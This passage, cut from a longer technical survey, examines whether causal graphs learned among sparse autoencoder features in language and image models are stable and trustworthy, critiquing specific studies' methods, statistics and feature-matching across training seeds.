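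The best reply is that such arrows describe the concepts in the text. Song, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation*, fit a model with two kinds of edges between features at one layer:

zₜ = B zₜ₋₁ + M zₜ + noise

Here zₜ is the vector of features at token t. The matrix B holds effects from the previous token, though their general model also allows longer delays. The matrix M holds "instantaneous" effects within the same token, which they interpret as semantic or syntactic relationships, such as two concepts usually occurring together or ruling each other out. They prove that, under certain conditions, the data determine both the features and the graph.

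This is a reasonable way to read a feature graph, and it makes the edges interesting as a description of what the model represents. But an arrow from "France" to "Paris" would then be a claim about how people write about France. To test it, we would have to change the text rather than set the "France" feature inside the network. Some relationships also have no natural direction. If two concepts rule each other out, neither has to come first, but M cannot have cycles, so an edge between them must still point one way.

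The proof also requires the features to have a smooth probability density that is positive everywhere. Ordinary SAE coefficients are exactly zero on most inputs, so they have no such density, and the guarantee doesn't apply to them.

For fields such as climate science, *Causal discovery on vector-valued variables and consistency-guided aggregation* (Ninad, Wahl and colleagues, 2025) suggests instead treating a whole vector as one variable when its components are nearly deterministic functions of each other or have no separate causal meaning. The usual assumptions may hold between vectors even if they fail among the components of each one. The paper also warns against reducing each vector to a summary such as its first principal component, since the causal link may involve a different component. In a neural network, though, the obvious vectors are whole layers, and we already know how those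 connect. The approach would be more useful with groups of related features at different layers.

### What FCI and methods for determinism recover

FCI (fast causal inference) deletes edges by testing for independence, as PC does, but it doesn't assume causal sufficiency and it returns several kinds of edges. Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020), in *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*, used FCI to find which visible properties of birds and chest X-rays affect an image classifier's output. In their graphs, A → B means that A causes B, possibly through other variables. A ↔ B means that a hidden variable causes both. A ∘→ B means that A may cause B, they may share a hidden cause, or both may be true.

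FCI can get the earlier network U = X + Y and W = Y + Z right even if Y is missing from the table. Suppose the table has columns for X, U, W and Z. X is independent of W, but both depend on U, so U is a collider and the edge between U and W has an arrowhead at U. By the same reasoning with U and Z, the edge also has an arrowhead at W. The result is U ↔ W, which correctly indicates a hidden common cause. If the table contains only U and W, FCI can't determine the kind of edge between them.

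However, FCI still assumes causal faithfulness, and Sani and colleagues explicitly exclude deterministic relationships among their image properties. In the copy example, FCI deletes the same two edges as PC. Sani and colleagues also note that users can tell FCI that certain variables don't cause each other. Features from a single layer don't cause each other, so every edge between them would have to be ↔. FCI could still find dependencies among these features, but it would have no directions to learn.

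Other methods allow determinism but assume causal sufficiency. DGES, from Li and colleagues, works in three steps:

1. Find the smallest groups of variables in which some variables determine another.
2. Run a modified GES that ignores any independence caused by such a group.
3. Search all possible graphs over these groups and their neighbours for the sparsest one that fits.

If V₃ = V₁ + V₂ and Z depends on V₃, a single edge from V₃ explains Z as well as two edges from V₁ and V₂, so DGES can find that V₃ is the parent. The guarantee requires Z to have fewer parents in the group than the group's size minus one. Z can therefore have at most one parent in a group of three and none in a group of two, so the guarantee doesn't cover the example of a variable and its copy. On the census data, DGES joined occupation to one version of income and age to the other, a split the data can't justify because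 the two income columns are proportional.

The table compares the options, including *PCD*, a version of PC in the Tetrad software package. PCD looks for variables that nearly determine each other and avoids the misleading tests.

| Method | Allows hidden common causes | Allows determinism | Limit for activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCI | yes | no | isolates Z in the copy example |
| DGES | no | yes | can't tell a copy from its original |
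| PCD | no | yes | has to detect the determinism first |
| Yang and colleagues | yes, if linear | yes | each effect needs a source of variation that its cause lacks |

Yang and colleagues allow both problems at once, but only if the system is linear and the underlying sources can be separated using the data, for example because the sources are non-Gaussian. A pure copy fails their last condition, and they note that when one variable determines another, we can't tell from observations which is the cause.

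In the copy example, Y always equals X, so Z = Y, Z = X and Z = (X + Y)/2, each plus the same noise, give exactly the same data, and better statistics can't distinguish them. Raising Y by 1 while holding X fixed would distinguish them, because it raises Z by 1, 0 and 0.5 respectively. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) makes the general point for SAE features that two response functions can agree on all the observed data and differ in a direction in which the data never vary. Lippe, Cohen and Gavves (2021), in *Efficient Neural Causal Discovery without Acyclicity Constraints*, likewise conclude that only interventions can identify deterministic variables. We can intervene in a network, but setting Y to a value different from X creates a state that no input produces. Bleher raises this problem for setting activations to zero.

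### Mostly zeros, and a fixed number of features

Suppose two features are each active on 15 of 300 questions. If they are independent, we expect both to be active on fewer than one question. If we record only whether each feature is active, two shared questions give a correlation of 0.09, which isn't significant, and three give 0.16, which is. A bootstrap sample that omits one of the three can therefore lose the edge. The usual test also assumes roughly Gaussian data, but a column with 285 zeros is far from Gaussian.

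Using tokens as rows gives larger tables, but tokens from the same prompt aren't independent. With 300 prompts of 100 tokens each, PC treats the table as 30,000 independent rows, and the correlation required for an edge falls to 0.01, from 0.11 with one row per prompt. If the tokens within a prompt are similar, PC will keep many false edges, so a resample should draw whole prompts.

Some dependencies come from the SAE itself. Meherab and colleagues used a TopK SAE, which keeps the 13 largest coefficients for each input and sets the rest to zero. Because exactly 13 of the 256 features are active, one feature can be active only if another isn't. We can work out the resulting correlation for features that are otherwise interchangeable. Let v be the variance of a feature's on/off state and c the covariance between two of them. The total number of active features never varies, so

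256v + 256 × 255c = 0,

and the correlation c/v is −1/255, or about −0.004. (For the coefficients themselves it is somewhat closer to zero, because their sizes vary.)

This dependence would be too weak to notice with 300 questions. With a million independent rows, PC's first round would keep the edge between any given pair about 97% of the time, so nearly all 32,640 pairs would have a highly stable edge. The dependence is real in that more data confirm it, but it comes from the rule that selects the features.

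Conditioning on other features makes the negative correlation stronger. The partial correlation between two features is −1/(255 − m) given the states of m others. It reaches −1 given all 254 others, because if 12 of those are active, exactly one of the remaining two must be. The states of 255 features always determine the last one, so TopK also violates causal faithfulness.

A similar problem arises in compositional data, such as percentages that add up to 100, where each value is determined by the others. *Compositional Covariate Importance Testing via Partial Conjunction of Bivariate Hypotheses* (2025) explains that the fixed sum breaks the intersection property. It tests variables in pairs instead, because one can still rise as the other falls when the rest are held fixed. The same idea might help with TopK features, although TopK fixes the number of active features, not their sum.

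### Knowing the order of the layers

Causal direction is easier to determine in a network than in most other systems. Features at layer 9 can't affect features at layer 3 in the same pass, so we know the direction of any causal link between the two layers before we look at the data. In a graph of 64 features spread evenly over four layers, layer order fixes the direction of 1,536 of the 2,016 possible edges. The other 480 are between features in the same layer, which can't directly affect each other. Tetrad accepts such an ordering as background knowledge. The ordering gives no directions if all the features come from one layer.

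Knowing the order also avoids many of the problems caused by near-cancellation. In the three-variable example, Uhler and colleagues point out that someone who knows the order X₁, X₂, X₃ needs to check only whether X₁ and X₂ are correlated, and whether each of them predicts X₃ given the other. There is no need to condition on X₃ when testing X₁ and X₂, so the edge between them stays in the graph.

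But the layer order doesn't show which of two copies affects a later feature. If a feature at layer 6 copies one at layer 3, both come before a feature at layer 9, and the residual stream lets either affect it directly. The order also doesn't rule out hidden common causes. An arrow between layers 3 and 9 can only point from 3 to 9, but the dependence behind it may still come from a feature at layer 2 that isn't in the table.

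## Which studies have learned feature graphs, and what did they check?

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have run PC, GES or LiNGAM on bootstrap samples of features inside a neural network. Researchers mostly learn feature graphs with regression or continuous optimisation. *Linear Causal Representation Learning by Topological Ordering, Pruning, and Disentanglement* (2025) uses a method fairly close to LiNGAM. It uses independent component analysis to help put hidden features in causal order, and applies the method to the output of language models.

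The main studies of feature graphs support their edges with scores, theorems, tests on new text, or interventions, but one small project counted how often each edge reappeared in new samples. Judging by its results, roughly half the edges in any single run were false.

### An ablation inside the fitted model

Meherab and colleagues fitted a graph to each of three reasoning benchmarks, with 226, 260 and 234 edges. To test whether the graphs identify causally important features, they defined a "causal fidelity score":

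1. Choose the 20 features with the most outgoing edges, and 20 random features to compare them with.
2. Set each feature's coefficient to zero and calculate how much the features it points to change.
3. Divide each chosen feature's effect by a random feature's effect, cap the ratio at 10, and average the 20 ratios.

They also scored features chosen by other rules. The averages over three benchmarks and five random seeds were:

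| Rule for choosing the 20 features | Score |
|---|---|
| Most outgoing edges in the graph | 5.65 |
| Highest variance | 3.38 |
| Largest coefficients | 2.48 |
| Random | 1.03 |

This looks like an intervention, but step 2 happens inside the fitted linear model and GPT-2 never runs. Setting feature i to zero changes the model's prediction for feature j by exactly cᵢwᵢⱼ, where cᵢ is the coefficient of feature i and wᵢⱼ is the weight of the edge. The effect of feature i is then

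Δᵢ = (sum of cᵢ over all inputs) × (average weight of i's outgoing edges).

The formula counts a false edge as much as a true edge of the same weight. In the earlier network with U = X + Y and W = Y + Z, a regression of W on U gives a weight of 0.5. Setting U to zero would therefore change W according to the formula, but W stays the same in the network.

Step 3 also favours well-connected features automatically. A random feature with no outgoing edges has no effect, so the ratio hits the cap of 10. Meherab and colleagues acknowledge that the ratio often hit the cap, and conclude that the true score is higher than reported. But these ratios are large only because their denominators are nearly zero. If half the random features had no outgoing edges, and the well-connected features had 1.3 times the effect of the other half, the score would be 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1.3 = 5.65.

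The random baseline is hard to reconcile with this. If a third of the features had no outgoing edges, comparing random features with other random features should give a score of at least 2.7, because many of those ratios would also reach the cap. The reported baseline is 1.032 ± 0.034 on all three benchmarks, even though their graphs differ. Meherab and colleagues describe it as close to 1 "by construction", so they may have calculated it differently.

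They also found that removing the penalty for cycles lowered the score to about 4.2, and took this as evidence that the penalty helps recover a plausible causal order. A simpler explanation is that in a graph without cycles, features late in the order have few or no outgoing edges, so more of the ratios hit the cap whether or not the order is right.

The graphs may contain cycles. Meherab and colleagues describe their method as DAGMA-style, but the acyclicity function they give is the one from NOTEARS, with a fixed penalty weight. The function's final value was about 5 × 10⁻⁴. That is large enough to allow two features to have arrows of weight 0.15 in both directions, and the score counts any weight above 0.01 as an edge.

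A histogram in the paper shows LogiQA prompts with close to zero words, because the dataset stores the passages in separate fields. The paper doesn't make clear whether GPT-2 received the passages. If it didn't, the prompts were nearly empty for the benchmark with the highest score (5.77).

Meherab and colleagues acknowledge that their model is linear and covers only one layer of one small network, and that they compared it with simplified versions of other methods. For example, they used the variance rule in place of ROME, a method that corrupts the input and tracks which activations restore the answer. They recommend treating the graphs as partial evidence.

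### The same score can come from different edges

Meherab and colleagues call the graphs stable across seeds in the same paper's abstract. Their evidence is that the score varied little, with a standard deviation of 0.625 over the 15 combinations of benchmark and seed. They don't report how many edges any two runs shared.

Two graphs that share no edges can have the same score if their outgoing edges are equally strong and equally concentrated in a few features. The Jaccard index, the number of shared edges divided by the number found in either graph, would measure the overlap directly. Two random graphs with 226 edges each among the 4,032 ordered pairs of 64 features would share about 13 edges, for a Jaccard index of 0.03. A value near 0.03 would mean that the seed determined almost all of the edges, and a value near 1 would support the claim in the abstract. If the seed also changes the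 SAE, one would first have to match the features across the two SAEs.

Even a high overlap wouldn't show that the edges survive resampling, because all five seeds used the same 300 questions per benchmark for both fitting and evaluation. Changing the seed only tests whether the optimisation depends on its random starting point.

### What a theorem can guarantee

Song and colleagues support their graphs with a proof that the data determine the features and the edges between them, both across tokens and within one. Besides a smooth density that is positive everywhere, which ordinary SAE coefficients don't have, the proof needs further assumptions:

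- Activations are a linear mixture of the features, and the features' noise terms are independent of one another and over time.
- Earlier features influence the distribution of later ones in sufficiently varied ways.
- No feature has a neighbour that is also connected to all of its other neighbours. Tight clusters of related features can violate this.
- Two features with an edge between them within a token have different parents among the earlier tokens.
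- The learned model has the fewest edges of all models that fit equally well.

These assumptions are hard to check on real activations because most of them concern features that nobody observes directly. The theorem also requires the model to reproduce the data distribution exactly. It gives no estimate of how many edges will be wrong with a finite number of tokens, so stability has to be tested empirically even if every assumption holds.

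*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) makes more cautious claims about a similar method. It fits a sparse linear model to a transformer's internal variables but doesn't appeal to identifiability theorems, because causal sufficiency, independent noise and linearity "hold only approximately" in transformers. Its stated goal is to find a skeleton of dependencies, using the linear model as a convenient stand-in for the real computation.

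Song and colleagues' method did well in simulations that met its assumptions. With three hidden features and about 51 million samples, the learned edge weights closely matched the true ones. With 128 to 1,024 features and 50 million samples, the average correlation between true and learned features was about 0.9, but these larger simulations did not measure how well the method recovered the edges. One competing method ran out of memory above 200 features, and another could not go beyond 16.

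They then tried text with known patterns. In some American legal documents, for instance, "APPEALS" appears near the start and "AFFIRMED" near the end. They divided the weight of the edge between the two matching features by the standard deviation of all the weights, which gave 19.95 for legal text, 8.63 for XML files and 2.66 for emails. An ordinary SAE followed by a regression scored below 1 on all three. Part of this gap may come from the sparsity penalty, which pushes most weights towards zero and so shrinks the standard deviation. Song and colleagues don't mention a penalty in the regression.

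### Plausible edges in real text

Song and colleagues took their real activations from Pythia-160M, a small language model, using 50 million tokens. Most of their examples come from a model of these activations with 3,072 features and edges that span up to 20 tokens. One edge runs from nationality adjectives such as "Japanese" to the nouns that follow them, with a weight of 0.81. Another runs from a feature for months to a feature for full dates within the same token, with a weight of 0.02.

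Many of these edges make sense, but the same feature can get different labels on different edges. Feature 2592 has at least five descriptions in the paper's tables: as a feature for "decision" and "observance", for court locations, for "research", for "magazine" and for the programming term "module". If a feature responds to this many things, it isn't hard to find a sensible description for an edge between it and another feature.

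For each pair of features, they kept the largest weight across the 20 delays, which also favours large weights. If a pair has no link at any delay and its 20 estimates are independent and normally distributed, the largest will on average be 1.87 standard errors above zero.

All eight within-token edges in the paper's tables run from a higher-numbered feature to a lower-numbered one, whereas edges between tokens run both ways. In the three-feature simulation, Song and colleagues prevented cycles by allowing within-token edges in only one direction along the numbering, and the pattern suggests that they did the same here. This is reasonable in principle, because training also determines which feature gets which number and can give causes higher numbers than their effects. But training isn't guaranteed to find the right order for 3,072 features, so a second run might learn the same two features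 with the arrow reversed.

Song and colleagues used one seed for the main results and ran additional experiments with two others "for robustness", but they don't report whether the same edges appeared with all three. They also didn't test any edge by intervening on Pythia.

The first author has since argued in *Understanding Language Models 2* (Song, 2026) that researchers should first check that features recur across training runs, then learn the edges, and finally test whether the edges survive interventions on the model.

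### Thirty samples of 131,000 features

One researcher did repeat the edge search on new samples, with 131,000 SAE features from layer 10 of Gemma 2 27B. The procedure had four steps:

1. For each feature, find the features most correlated with it.
2. Predict the feature from these candidates with the lasso, which sets many weights to zero.
3. Join two features if each helps to predict the other.
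4. Repeat on 30 random samples of web text. For each sample, also shuffle every feature's values separately and run the search again.

As in Meinshausen and Bühlmann's check on gene data, any edge in the shuffled data is false. Shuffling preserves how often each feature is active, so the number of such edges gives an estimate of how many false edges to expect in the real data:

| Samples in which the edge appears | Edges, real data | Edges, shuffled data | Estimated share of false edges |
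|---|---|---|---|
| at least 1 | 204,609 | 196,273 | 96% |
| at least 2 | 57,047 | 1,981 | 3.5% |
| at least 3 | 31,429 | 110 | 0.35% |
| at least 5 | 15,165 | 1 | under 0.01% |
| at least 10 | 5,286 | 0 | 0% |
| at least 20 | 1,389 | 0 | 0% |
| all 30 | 302 | 0 | 0% |

About 72% of the edges appeared in only one sample. The shuffled data contained more of these edges than the real data, so chance alone could explain them.

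Adding up the appearances in the table gives between 12,000 and 16,000 edges per real sample, compared with about 6,600 per shuffled sample. Roughly half the edges in a graph from a single run would therefore be false. Requiring an edge to appear in at least two of the 30 samples lowers the estimated share of false edges to 3.5%.

The shuffled data also show why the exchangeability condition of Meinshausen and Bühlmann is unrealistic for SAE features. If false edges were equally likely for all of the roughly 8.6 billion possible pairs, we would expect about two pairs to have an edge in more than one shuffled sample, but 1,981 did. Some pairs are far more prone to false edges than others, perhaps because SAE features differ so much in how often they are active. The shuffled comparison accounts for these differences, although one shuffle per sample gives only a rough estimate.

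Edges outside the 302 found in every sample may also be real. The study used 200 activation samples per feature, so it could reliably detect only fairly strong dependencies. A real edge with a 90% chance of being detected in each sample would appear in all 30 only 4% of the time. If the chance per sample were 10%, an edge would appear at least twice 82% of the time. The usual cutoff of half the samples would keep between 1,389 and 5,286 edges.

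The 302 most stable edges connect 227 features. Many of these features are in tiny groups that seem to be near-duplicates, with very similar directions in activation space. Other small groups have a recognisable grammatical theme, such as possessive pronouns or forms of "to be". One large group of 98 features is harder to interpret.

These edges have no arrows, and the researcher rightly presents them as conditional dependencies, not causal links. The shuffled data contain no dependence, so an edge that comes from a common cause, such as the one between U and W, would easily pass the comparison. The lasso can also join two independent causes of the same effect, such as the gas level and the igniter in the grill example, because it predicts each feature from many others at once. All the features come from one layer. The researcher also notes that their activations aren't Gaussian, so a missing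 edge doesn't establish conditional independence.

### Testing the edges on new text

One can also test whether a finished graph's edges hold in new data, without repeating the search. *When Trees Are Not Enough* (Shen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) did this with 30,720 features from layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B. Its method trains the SAE and the graph together. A feature can have no parents, one or several, and the method compares whole sets of parents instead of adding edges one at a time.

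The arrows in these graphs run from broad features to more specific ones. For example, a feature for references to appellants in lawsuits has three parents, which respond to appeal proceedings, to words such as "appeal" and "appellant", and to the parties in a lawsuit. In text set aside for testing, all three parents were active together at 448 positions, and the appellant feature was active at 442 of those. It was active at 484 positions in total.

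Shen and colleagues fixed the graph and then tested samples of its edges on this unseen text. The dependence held for 99.75% of the sampled relations with one parent and 97% of those with several. For a graph built afterwards on an ordinary SAE, the figures were 71.5% and 32.6%. These results are good evidence that the dependencies are real for text of this kind.

However, this test is easier to pass than a repeated search. In the earlier example, where Y is a copy of X and Z depends on Y, an edge from X to Z predicts new data as well as an edge from Y to Z. Both edges would pass the test even if repeated searches chose X half the time and Y the other half. Shen and colleagues reduce this problem by accepting a set of parents only if it beats the alternatives by a margin. They also report that 3.06% of the graph changed in the last round of training, compared with 18.2% in an earlier round.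 This indicates that one training run was settling on a graph, but another run could settle on a different one.

Not every edge was meaningful, even though stability was high. Shen and colleagues tested a sample of relations on unseen text, checked whether the child adds information beyond its parents, and had a language model judge whether the relation makes sense. Only 69.6% passed all three checks.

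They did run interventions on Gemma, adding or removing individual features associated with the first letters of words. Their features changed the model's output more on average than features from an ordinary SAE did. But this tests how a feature affects the output, not how a parent feature affects its child in the same layer.

### Graphs that use interventions

Two studies with much smaller graphs intervened on the network itself. In *Causal Learning and Explanation of Deep Neural Networks via Autoencoded Activations*, Harradon, Druce and Ruttenberg (2018) inserted autoencoders at several depths of three image classifiers, years before SAEs became popular. They set each learned feature to zero with probability 0.1 and recorded the effects on later features and the output.

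Harradon and colleagues fixed the edges in advance, connecting every feature in one layer to every feature in the next, and used the data only to estimate the strength of the effects. The edges therefore can't appear or disappear between samples, although the estimated effects can vary. In a pedestrian detector, a feature for a person's outline had an average effect of 0.097 on the output, compared with 0.0007 for a feature that responded to feet. They suggested learning the structure in future work to keep larger graphs manageable.

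Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026) learned the edges in *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*. They look for a small number of hidden factors that summarise how groups of neurons influence later neurons. Their proof that the data determine these factors assumes causal sufficiency and causal faithfulness. It also requires each factor to have two "anchor" neurons, one that influences only that factor and one influenced only by it.

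They trained five small networks, each with 96 hidden neurons, to decide whether a number is divisible by 6. For each network, they recorded 200,000 ordinary runs and another 48,000 in which they replaced one neuron's activation with its value from another input. The algorithm knew the order of the layers. They fitted 60 versions of the model per network and kept the one that best predicted held-out data. The table shows how strongly the best-matching factor depended on various properties of the number, using a measure that also detects nonlinear relationships:

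| Property of the number | Average dependence |
|---|---|
| Divisible by 2 | 0.88 |
| Divisible by 6 | 0.55 |
| Divisible by 3 | 0.32 |
| Sum of digits | 0.16 |
| Divisible by 5 (control) | 0.14 |
| Divisible by 7 (control) | 0.07 |
| Divisible by 11 (control) | 0.03 |

The result for divisibility by 2 is convincing, and it held up fairly well across the five networks. The sum of digits, which people use to check divisibility by 3, scored barely higher than one of the controls. Saulus and colleagues note that the network may use a different method from people.

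All of this concerns the factors. Saulus and colleagues don't report whether the edges between neurons and factors were the same in different fits, although the 60 fits per network would have allowed at least a rough comparison. In simulations with known factors, they noted that accuracy and the best settings varied considerably from one graph to another.

The correct edges are also unclear. Saulus and colleagues note that every neuron in one hidden layer is a parent of every neuron in the next. Two factors, one between the first and second layers and one between the second and third, are enough to reproduce that wiring exactly, and neither needs to correspond to a concept such as divisibility by 2. A more informative graph requires choosing a minimum effect size for an edge, and the edges depend on that choice even with interventional data.

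## Are the features themselves the same from run to run?

An edge from feature 18 to feature 40 has meaning only within the SAE that defines those two features. SAE training starts from random weights set by a number called the seed, and changing the seed reorders the features and often changes their directions. To check whether a second SAE gives the same edge, we first have to find its versions of features 18 and 40, if it has them.

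### Matching the features of two SAEs

Each feature has two weight vectors. Its decoder vector is the direction it adds to the reconstruction, and its encoder vector determines how strongly it responds to an activation. Researchers compare two features by the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. In a space of 768 dimensions, the best match for a given direction among 32,768 random ones typically has a cosine of about 0.15, so a cosine of 0.7 is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

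The simplest way to match features is to take each one's nearest neighbour in the other SAE, but then several features can share a partner. A one-to-one assignment avoids this by pairing all the features at once to maximise total cosine similarity. In practice the choice hardly matters. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) tried both in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* and got nearly the same matched features, with a Jaccard index of 0.978.

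How one scores the matches matters much more. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, count a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors lead to the same partner and both cosines are at least 0.7. Gerasimov and colleagues require only a decoder cosine of at least 0.7, but they check each feature against many other SAEs. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper with the same first author as the study of edges between tokens, use a mean correlation coefficient:

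MCC = (1/n) Σ |cos(aᵢ, bᵢ)|,

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the decoder vectors of the i-th matched pair. This is an average similarity and not a share of features. It equals 0.80 if every pair has a cosine of 0.80, but also if 60% of pairs match perfectly and the other 40% have a cosine of 0.50.

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, show how much the share of matching features depends on the criterion for a match. They trained one SAE on 50 million tokens and another on 500 million, both on Gemma 2 2B. Matching by encoder vector and by decoder vector gave the same partner for 83% of features, but only 29% also had both cosines above 0.7. With 5 million tokens, the figures were 67% and 2%. Two of the three example pairs in the paper have the same feature number in both SAEs, which would be extremely unlikely by chance, so the SAEs probably started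 from the same random weights. Fewer features would presumably match between SAEs with different seeds.

### Pessimistic and optimistic results

| Study | Network | Features in the SAE | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | 131,000 | share with both cosines at least 0.7 | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M | 32,768 | share with both cosines at least 0.7 | 42% |
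| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 16,384 | share with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7, averaged over 95 other SAEs | 75% |
| Song and colleagues | Pythia-160M | 16,384 | mean decoder cosine | 0.80 |

The different scores explain only part of this gap. Song and colleagues found that 83% of their pairs had a cosine above 0.58, which is far more agreement than Paulo and Belrose found in the same language model. But Song and colleagues used half as many features, and Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs with fewer features agree more. Song and colleagues also used the residual stream instead of the output of an MLP layer, and for each type of SAE they picked the settings that gave the highest agreement. So 0.80 is closer to what careful tuning can achieve than to what a typical SAE achieves.

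The studies disagree about which type of SAE is more stable. Paulo and Belrose found more agreement between ReLU SAEs than between TopK SAEs. ReLU SAEs keep every positive coefficient and rely on a penalty to make most coefficients zero. Gerasimov and colleagues also found ReLU SAEs more stable. With about 60 features active per token, 81% of ReLU features reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, compared with 52% of TopK features. The ReLU SAE reconstructed the activations less well, explaining 83% of their variance compared with 89% for TopK. But Song and colleagues got the highest scores from TopK. Their ReLU SAEs had more features that were almost never active, which lower an average taken over the whole dictionary. This could explain why their result differs, but nobody has tested it directly.

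Song and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect TopK SAEs to learn the same features from run to run. If exactly k features are active on each input, the reconstruction is perfect, and no two sets of coefficients produce the same activation, then sufficiently varied data determine the dictionary up to the order and scale of its features. But for a dictionary of d features, the theorem requires k × C(d, k)² particular combinations of coefficients, where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k features out of d. Their smallest simulation, with 16 features and 3 active, would need 940,800 combinations but had only 50,000 data points. TopK still recovered the true features with a mean cosine of 0.97, which is better evidence that runs will agree than the theorem is.

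Agreement between SAEs fell when the dictionary was the wrong size, and nobody knows the right dictionary size for a language model. With 160 learned features for 80 true ones, each SAE recovered the true features well (0.95), but two SAEs agreed less with each other (0.77), because several learned features could match the same true one and the match differed from run to run.

The studies agree that common features are more stable than rare ones. In Song and colleagues' TopK SAEs, the mean cosine similarity rose from 0.51 for the rarest features to 0.96 for the most common. Meherab and colleagues built their graphs from the 64 most frequently active features, which is somewhat reassuring. More training also helps up to a point, but after 10 billion tokens, about 8% of the features in Gerasimov and colleagues' main setup still reappeared in at most 5% of the other SAEs.

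### The same space, divided differently

A feature can fail to reappear even though the new SAE represents the same information. Suppose that one SAE has three features with perpendicular directions d₁, d₂ and d₃, and that another has

e₁ = (2d₁ + 2d₂ − d₃)/3
e₂ = (−d₁ + 2d₂ + 2d₃)/3
e₃ = (2d₁ − d₂ + 2d₃)/3.

These are also perpendicular and span the same space, but no cosine between the two sets exceeds 0.67, so every feature fails the 0.7 test. Suppose a feature in a later layer responds only to d₁, with a weight of 1. The network computes the same thing whichever SAE we use, but the first SAE gives a graph with one edge into that feature, and the second gives three edges, with weights of 2/3, −1/3 and 2/3. (This example ignores the rule that SAE coefficients can't be negative.)

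Gerasimov and colleagues argue that many unstable features arise in this way. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 with different seeds and compared the unstable features. The main directions spanned by one SAE's unstable features also accounted for most of the variation among another SAE's unstable features. In a simulation with 80 ordinary features and 20 that lay in one plane, the ordinary features almost always reappeared, while those in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time.

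The evidence from GPT-2 is less clear than the evidence from the simulation. The space of unstable features in GPT-2 has an effective dimension of about 60% of the full space, so it isn't a small, well-defined region. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that other mechanisms may also make features unstable. They found that individual unstable features matter less than stable ones, since removing four times as many of them did much less harm to reconstruction and next-token prediction.

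### Matched features can have different effects

A high cosine doesn't guarantee that two features do the same thing, because they may be active on different inputs. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) tested this in two image networks, DINOv2 and SigLIP, with ReLU SAEs. Li removed a feature, recorded the change in the network's output, and then did the same with its match from another seed. A pair passed if the two changes differed by at most half the size of the first change.

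| Network and layer | All matched pairs that pass | Pairs with both cosines above 0.7 that pass |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 12% | 59% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 41% | 79% |
| DINOv2, layer 11, half as many features | 70% | 89% |

No pair with a lower cosine passed, so the 0.7 rule correctly rejects those pairs but also accepts many that fail. A formula in the paper helps explain why. At the layer where the features are, the squared difference between the two contributions, relative to the first, is

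1 + r² − 2rcρ,

where c is the decoder cosine, ρ measures how similarly the coefficients vary across inputs, and r is the ratio of their sizes. Even with the most favourable r, this is 1 − (cρ)², so it can only fall to the pass mark of 0.25 if cρ is at least 0.87. Two features with a decoder cosine of 0.7 fail at this layer even if their coefficients are perfectly proportional.

If the second SAE had just divided the same space differently, a combination of its features should reproduce the effect of one feature from the first. Li tested this by fitting a weighted sum of the contributions of all the second SAE's features. Of the 544 to 2,048 pairs per setting with a cosine of 0.7 or less, at most 11 then passed. So a different division of the space doesn't explain most of these failures, at least not one that fixed weights can undo. However, these SAEs were trained on only 4,000 images, and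 Ghosh and colleagues found that more data improves the matches in language models.

### What an attribution graph predicts

In another paper, Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, compared whole graphs between seeds. These graphs connect the features of an SAE at one layer to those of an SAE at the next. Their edges are derivatives, as in the attribution graphs of Ameisen and colleagues:

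W = E J D.

The columns of D are the decoder vectors of the earlier SAE, J is the derivative of the part of the network between the two layers, and the rows of E are the encoder vectors of the later SAE. The entry Wⱼᵢ is the predicted change in the score of later feature j per unit change in earlier feature i. This prediction is first-order, meaning it assumes the slope at the current activation stays constant.

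The score is what a TopK SAE computes before it keeps the k highest and sets the rest to zero, so a small change in a score can cause a large change in a coefficient. Suppose k is 2, and an intervention lowers the score of feature B by 0.03:

| Later feature | Score before → after | Coefficient before → after | Coefficient predicted by the attribution graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.00 → 5.00 | 5.00 → 5.00 | 5.00 |
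| B | 3.02 → 2.99 | 3.02 → 0 | 2.99 |
| C | 3.00 → 3.00 | 0 → 3.00 | 0 |

The graph gets every score right and two of the three coefficients wrong, because it assumes that the selected features stay the same.

Such switches are common. Li set single features to zero in five public pairs of TopK SAEs for three small Pythia models. In 74% to 89% of cases, this changed which features the next layer's SAE selected. The features that entered or left the selection accounted for 73% to 84% of the squared change in the coefficients. In a pair of ReLU SAEs, where coefficients have no such jumps, features that switched on or off accounted for only 5%.

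Li's "margin graph" adds the predicted change to every score and then selects the top k again. On the main public pair, this lowered the median error in the predicted coefficient changes from 74% to 12% of the size of the true change. Someone who only wants the new coefficients can rerun the network, which was 3.5 times as fast on a GPU for the 48 interventions Li timed.

But predicting the coefficients more accurately didn't improve predictions of the model's behaviour. Li put the predicted coefficients back into the model and measured its preference for a verb that agrees with its subject. The average error was 0.285 for the margin graph, 0.146 for the attribution graph, and 0.237 for assuming that nothing changes. The swaps between features imply a change in the activation that is typically 1.25 to 1.72 times as large as the real one, and in the real model a shift in the SAE's reconstruction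 error cancels the excess. Many of these swaps therefore reflect how the SAE describes the activation more than what the network computes. When ablating a feature changes a coefficient at the next layer, that change can be real and still exaggerate the causal link inside the network.

### Transferring a graph between seeds

To compare seeds, Li trained six pairs of SAEs on layers 3 and 4 of Pythia-70M with different initial weights. Each SAE had 16,384 features and selected 32 of them. Li then tried to reconstruct one seed's attribution graph from another's, either by pairing features one to one or by writing each feature's vectors as a sparse combination of the other seed's vectors. A score of 1 means a perfect reconstruction, and a graph with no edges scores 0.

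| Part of the first seed's graph to reconstruct | Features used from the second seed | Method | Score |
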